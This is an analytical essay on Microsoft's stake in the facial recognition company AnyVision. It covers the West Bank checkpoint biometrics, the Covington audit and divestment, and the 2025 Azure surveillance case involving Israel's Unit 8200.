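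AnyVision may have misrepresented itself to investors such as Microsoft, as a former employee suggested to Solon. Etshtein said in July 2018 that all the company's customers came from the private sector (Ravet, 2018, *Bosch Leads $28 Million Round for AI-Based Recognition Startup AnyVision*). AnyVision won a defense prize the same year, which is hard to reconcile with his statement. But with published accounts this contradictory, a careful investor would have asked to see the list of customers.

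Microsoft's best defense is that no such review could uncover military secrets that AnyVision may have had no right to reveal. That excuses Microsoft for not knowing the details, but it doesn't explain why M12 would invest in a facial recognition company that could not discuss its military work, if that was the case. It also doesn't cover the checkpoint system, which AnyVision confirmed to NPR within weeks of TheMarker's report. Nadim Nashif, director of the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, complained that American companies talk about human rights and then invest "without thoroughly checking or restricting their operations".

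Microsoft told NBC in reply that it was going ahead with an outside audit. It had also asked AnyVision for a "robust board level review and compliance process", and AnyVision had agreed to both.

### The checkpoint system on its own

Critics had grounds to object even without the camera project. To work in Israel, a Palestinian needs a permit from the military, which takes the applicant's photograph and fingerprints and stores them in a database. At the crossing, the worker places an identity card on a sensor and looks into a camera. Software compares the worker's face with the stored photograph and opens the gate if they match. By August 2019 the database held records on about 450,000 of the West Bank's 2.7 million Palestinians, Israeli officials told NPR, up from a reported 383,000 in May.

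It is not clear how widely the army had installed the gates. Solon took the army's figure of 27 to mean 27 checkpoints. But in Eyewitness Blogs' *Have a safe and pleasant stay* (2019), a volunteer observer counted 27 automatic gates at Qalandiya alone, so the army's figure may refer to gates.

Before Qalandiya had the gates, workers waited there for up to two hours in a crush of people, and many got up in the middle of the night to arrive before dawn. After the upgrade, which also included new buildings and security equipment, crossing took about ten minutes. "Today we arrive and we immediately pass," a construction worker, Imad Khalil, told NPR. Another worker told the Associated Press that he had "no problem at all" with giving the army his biometric data in return for a steady job.

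But he could not have kept the job and refused the scan, because workers needed the biometric card to get through Qalandiya. Wages in Israel were much higher than in the West Bank, and jobs were easier to find. B'Tselem called it unacceptable that workers had no way to object. Israelis did not face this screening at the separate checkpoints they drove through.

AnyVision's comparison with airports is accurate about the technology. Both systems match one face with one record, and Israel uses facial recognition on its own citizens at passport control. The comparison is much less convincing about the people being scanned, because Palestinian workers have no say over the army that runs the checkpoints, unlike Israeli travelers, who can vote for the government that runs the airport. Some checkpoints also control movement into mostly Palestinian areas, such as East Jerusalem.

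Microsoft's principles cover little of this. The notice and consent principle does not apply to an army. The non-discrimination principle bans only unlawful discrimination. Freedom House described the legal arrangements in the West Bank as "fundamentally discriminatory", with different courts and laws for Israelis and Palestinians, so a system that treats the two groups differently may break no local law.

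The remaining principle is lawful surveillance. The gates restrict people's movement, which Smith counted among the freedoms democracy depends on. But soldiers checked permits at these crossings long before AnyVision existed, and the software mostly made an existing restriction faster to enforce. Microsoft had also agreed to supply an American prison, where people have even less choice, so it would probably have accepted the checkpoint system.

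Nashif objected to making the checkpoints faster. In his view, better checkpoints meant "more sustainability for the occupation", because they made it easier to maintain a system that Palestinians want to end. Jessica Montell of the Israeli human rights group HaMoked made a similar point to NPR. This is a serious moral argument against the investment, but it is hard to base on the principles, which cover how a customer uses the software, not whether the customer should be governing the people it scans.

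The principles would matter more if the army recorded each crossing and used the records to trace people's movements. The gates would then be used for surveillance as well as identity checks, even without cameras deeper in the West Bank. COGAT refused to say whether it used the data beyond the crossings, so this remained possible.

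## The audit, the divestment and the question of control

Microsoft used its audit rights in October 2019, the month NBC published its investigation. It hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law firm, Covington & Burling. The choice became public in November. Solon reported in *Microsoft asks Eric Holder to audit AnyVision over use of facial recognition* that Uber had hired Holder in 2017 to investigate allegations of sexual harassment, and that Airbnb had hired him in 2016 to help write its anti-discrimination policies. AnyVision told NBC that it welcomed the audit, according to Biometric Update.

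### What the auditors looked for, and where

Accounts of Holder's task differ slightly. Solon wrote that Holder would determine whether AnyVision complied with Microsoft's ethical principles, which suggests all six. O'Brien (2020), in *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial-recognition startup*, described the question more narrowly, as whether the uses of AnyVision's technology complied with Microsoft's principles "against using facial recognition for mass surveillance". The difference matters most for the checkpoint system, because the narrower question would have required Covington to decide only whether the gates amounted to mass surveillance, not whether they were acceptable.

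Covington's lawyers interviewed AnyVision's employees and some people outside the company. The lawyers also read its accounting records, technical specifications and other documents, watched demonstrations of its products and visited its offices in Holon, near Tel Aviv.

It made sense to examine AnyVision's accounts, because a camera network across the West Bank would have needed licenses, installation and support, and somebody would normally have paid for them. But a secret customer can pay through another contractor or under a vague description. The specifications and demonstrations were probably less useful, because AnyVision's user guide already showed that Better Tomorrow could follow a person from camera to camera. The dispute was over whether the army had used it that way, and the army's records and staff could have settled that better than anything at AnyVision's offices in Holon.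 Press reports of the audit don't identify the outside people Covington interviewed, and they mention no visit to a military site.

Covington acknowledged that legal restrictions on sensitive information had limited its work, according to Globes' *Microsoft to sell AnyVision stake*. Globes did not report which laws applied or how much information they kept from the lawyers. The restrictions may have covered only minor details, such as the technical layout of the crossings, or they may have covered the project Microsoft had hired Covington to investigate, since AnyVision's prize-winning work for the Defense Ministry was classified.

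### The result of 27 March 2020

Microsoft and AnyVision jointly announced the outcome on 27 March 2020. According to their statement on M12's website, the evidence available to Covington showed that the mass surveillance program alleged in the press had never run on AnyVision's software. Covington therefore "could not substantiate a breach" of the facial recognition pledge that AnyVision had signed. Covington also confirmed that the technology was in use at checkpoints between the West Bank and Israel, as AnyVision had said.

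The first conclusion is much stronger than the second. It is a flat denial, and since it covers the past, it should also apply to whatever AnyVision did before its 2018 prize. In the second, "could not substantiate" means only that the lawyers did not find proof. Both conclusions depend on the evidence the lawyers had. Some reports dropped these qualifications. Weiss, for example, wrote that Holder's team had concluded that AnyVision had not violated its pledge.

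The denial also covers only mass surveillance in the West Bank. It doesn't rule out a smaller system for following a few named suspects, or sales elsewhere to customers who would have failed Microsoft's test, such as those the press had reported in Russia and Hong Kong. The denial covers the cameras in NBC's Jerusalem video only if Covington counted East Jerusalem as part of the West Bank.

Microsoft and AnyVision also did not state that the checkpoint system was consistent with the six principles. Covington knew about the system and still reported no breach of the pledge, so either the pledge allowed it or the lawyers had not been asked about it. Outsiders can't tell which without the text of the pledge.

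### The audit and NBC's sources

Five people had told NBC that AnyVision's software powered a secret surveillance project, but Covington's lawyers concluded that it did not. Both could be right if the army ran a project that the sources considered mass surveillance and the lawyers did not. The sources could also have been wrong about whose software the army used.

The other possibility is that the project existed and the lawyers could not see it. The more likely that was, the less the audit should change anyone's mind. Assuming an audit would always clear an innocent company, a reader who gave the allegation a 50 percent chance of being true in October 2019 should lower that estimate to about 9 percent if Covington had only a 10 percent chance of missing a real project. If secrecy laws raised the chance of missing it to 80 percent, the estimate should fall only to about 44 percent.

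There are reasons to put the chance of a miss between these figures. Former prosecutors with access to a company's accounts and staff are hard to fool completely, and a project "throughout the West Bank" would have involved many employees. But those employees might have broken the law by discussing classified work with American lawyers. NBC's sources also spoke anonymously, which employees interviewed by the company's auditors could not easily do.

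The press accounts of Covington's findings also don't explain the Defense Prize. An innocent explanation would have removed the best evidence against AnyVision, though the company may not have been free to give one. The audit makes the allegation less likely than it looked in October 2019, but it doesn't show that NBC's sources invented it.

### Why Microsoft sold anyway

In October, Microsoft had said it would end the relationship if it found a violation. It found none but still ended the relationship. The joint statement presented the sale as an agreement "in the best interest of both enterprises". Microsoft said the audit had "reinforced the challenges" of holding a minority stake in a company that sells sensitive technology, because minority investors usually lack the oversight and control that Microsoft has over its own products. It would therefore stop making minority investments in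 companies that sell facial recognition worldwide and focus on commercial relationships.

The new policy ruled out minority stakes in all facial recognition companies, even those that did business with Microsoft. AnyVision already had commercial dealings with Microsoft, which is why Globes found the sale of the shares odd. iTnews' *Microsoft to divest AnyVision stake, end face recognition investing* reports that a spokesman had no buyer or sale date to announce and said that Microsoft's own work on facial recognition would not change.

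Microsoft's reason is plausible, but Microsoft knew most of it in June 2019. Anyone who buys a few percent of a company knows that the other shareholders can outvote them. Microsoft had also obtained more than most small investors get, including a signed pledge, a right to audit and, after the press reports, a promise of compliance reviews by AnyVision's board. The audit presumably showed Microsoft how little these helped in practice. Answering one question about one customer had taken about five months and involved a former attorney general, and the answer came with a warning that the law had kept some information out of reach. Microsoft could hardly repeat that process for every contract AnyVision signed.

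When Microsoft sold its stake, however, it gave up what influence it had over AnyVision. A former shareholder normally has no right to inspect a company's books and can no longer threaten to sell. AnyVision also kept the money M12 had invested. Microsoft would no longer profit from AnyVision's contracts, but the sale put no new limit on what AnyVision could sell to the Israeli army.

Campaigners gave a different explanation. Jewish Voice for Peace, an American group that opposes Israeli policy toward the Palestinians, had launched the #DropAnyVision campaign in the summer of 2019. It collected more than 75,000 signatures with MPower Change and SumOfUs, and activists and Microsoft employees delivered them to the company's headquarters in January 2020. Omar Barghouti, a co-founder of the boycott, divestment and sanctions (BDS) movement against Israel, called Microsoft's decision "a huge blow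 to this deeply complicit Israeli company". Mondoweiss, a news site sympathetic to the movement, wrote that the campaign had forced the audit.

NBC's reporting looks like a more immediate cause of Microsoft's decision to bring in Holder than the campaign does. The campaign had already been running for months, and Microsoft brought him in the same month that NBC published its sources' claims. Microsoft's new policy applied to every facial recognition company, not just Israeli ones, and Microsoft did not criticize Israel or accept the campaigners' account of the checkpoints.

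Yet bad publicity and a lack of control are largely compatible explanations for the divestment. Microsoft's lack of control over AnyVision became a problem because people were blaming Microsoft for what AnyVision's customers did. Without the press reports and the petition, M12 might have kept its small stake for years without supervising the company. A general policy also let Microsoft divest without accusing AnyVision of anything, which may be why AnyVision was willing to sign the statement.

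### The Azure case

Microsoft assumed that it could control a technology better by selling it directly. A case involving an Israeli military customer tested that assumption in 2025.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit intercepted the calls in Gaza and the West Bank, and its staff described the system's scale as "a million calls an hour", according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business. Three sources from the unit told the reporters that the army had used the recordings to plan airstrikes and justify arrests. Leaked Microsoft documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli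 military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026).

The six principles did not apply to this because it was not facial recognition. But Microsoft's standard terms of service prohibited customers from using Azure for mass surveillance of civilians, which is close to what the sixth principle was meant to prevent. Microsoft was also dealing directly with the customer.

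Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once that year. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its cloud or AI services had harmed people in Gaza, or that Israel's Defense Ministry had broken its terms. It also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the Guardian's report, it ordered a second review and hired Covington, the firm it had used to audit AnyVision.

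On 25 September, Brad Smith told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had searched Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but had not opened any of the ministry's data, to protect the customer's privacy. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access".

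When Microsoft sold a service directly, it could switch it off within weeks of deciding that a customer was breaking the rules, without having to sell a stake or persuade other shareholders. M12 never had that power over AnyVision. Earlier in the war, after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft had also approved some of Israel's requests for emergency help in rescuing hostages and refused others.

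But Microsoft could refuse those requests because Israel had to make them. Microsoft had much less control over how a customer used storage it had already bought. The Decoder reports that the unit had been keeping calls on Azure since 2022, so this apparently went on for about three years before Microsoft stopped it. Journalists discovered it, not Microsoft's own checks. Even in the second review, investigators did not listen to any recordings, and they could show only that the ministry's use of storage and AI services was consistent with the Guardian's account.

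This restraint is defensible, because a cloud company that read its customers' files whenever a newspaper accused them would itself be a danger to privacy, and hospitals, banks and governments would have reason to leave. But it also means that Microsoft cannot check directly whether a customer is obeying a rule about what it stores. Microsoft's own privacy promises limited the Azure investigation, as secrecy laws had limited the AnyVision one.

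Microsoft did not have full control over its own staff either. According to IHRB, engineers in Israel, some of them former members of Unit 8200, worked directly with the unit to build it a separate area within Azure. The first review missed this, and senior executives had to consider whether employees in Israel had concealed information from them. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in 2026 after an internal investigation, and Microsoft placed the Israeli business under its French subsidiary. If headquarters could not find out what its own local office was doing for the Israeli military, a seat on AnyVision's board, or even a majority of its shares, would probably not have been enough to oversee that company.

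The two reviews of 2025 are also relevant to interpreting the AnyVision audit. In May, Microsoft reported "no evidence" of a breach, but four months later it cut services to the same ministry. The difference was that journalists had since given the investigators specific allegations to check, backed by sources outside the company. A clean result can therefore mean little when the customer is an intelligence service and the investigators cannot question it or see its data. The 2025 reviews don't show that Covington missed anything at AnyVision, where it had specific allegations to start from.

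Switching off the service also did not necessarily end the surveillance. The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud, and the data appeared to leave the Netherlands soon after the first report. Smith described this problem in 2018, when he argued for a law because a less careful rival could take the contracts Microsoft refused.

### Microsoft's new controls

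Microsoft published its last account of the case, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, without a date. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, place the announcement on 4 June 2026. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promised five measures:

- a stricter review of national security contracts before it signs them
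- closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments
- regular reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security, and of how they apply when a project or the political situation changes
- clearer guidance for employees on what customers may do with its products
- a channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish

The first would have been the most useful in the AnyVision case, because Microsoft had the most leverage before M12 invested. The second deals with a difficulty that Covington probably also faced in Holon. An employee with a clearance may know exactly what a military customer is doing but be forbidden to tell the company's lawyers. Microsoft said it would keep obeying the laws on clearances, so it can give these employees clearer instructions, but it can't allow them to disclose what they know.

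None of the five measures lets Microsoft inspect what a customer stores. They should make it more likely that someone inside the company asks questions early, but Microsoft still depends on employees and journalists to find much of what those questions don't uncover.

Human rights groups wanted Microsoft to act against more than one military unit. In a letter released in October 2025, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and others called on it to suspend any business that contributed to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies (Human Rights Watch, *Israel/Palestine*, 2025). Microsoft continued to supply the Defense Ministry with software and other cloud services. In December 2026, two advocacy groups filed a privacy complaint against Microsoft in the Netherlands. They cited whistleblower evidence that linked data at Microsoft's Dutch facility to an Israeli government app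 that Palestinians use, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026).

### The principles and AnyVision since 2020

Microsoft tightened its rules on facial recognition after it divested from AnyVision. Later in 2020 it promised not to sell the technology to US police departments until a federal law regulated it, as Mui (2022) recalled in Fortune. Because the promise covered only US police, it would not have applied to a customer like the Israeli army.

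In June 2022 Microsoft began to require new customers to apply for access to its facial recognition services, and it stopped offering them software that claimed to read emotions from faces. Existing customers had a year to get approval, and those without it lost access from 30 June 2023. Microsoft now applied its principle about "scenarios" by requiring customers to describe the scenario before using the software, though it still had to trust the description.

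Microsoft confirmed in its June 2026 summary that the terms of use for all its cloud and AI services prohibit customers from facilitating "the mass surveillance of civilian populations". This rule is firmer than the sixth principle of 2018 because it applies to armies as well as the police and does not depend on what Microsoft believes about a project. Unit 8200 was subject to the same prohibition in 2025.

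AnyVision became Oosto in 2021 and now belongs to Metropolis. Its website still has a copy of the March 2020 joint statement, under the title *Ethics Update*, and a banner that reads "Oosto is now Metropolis".
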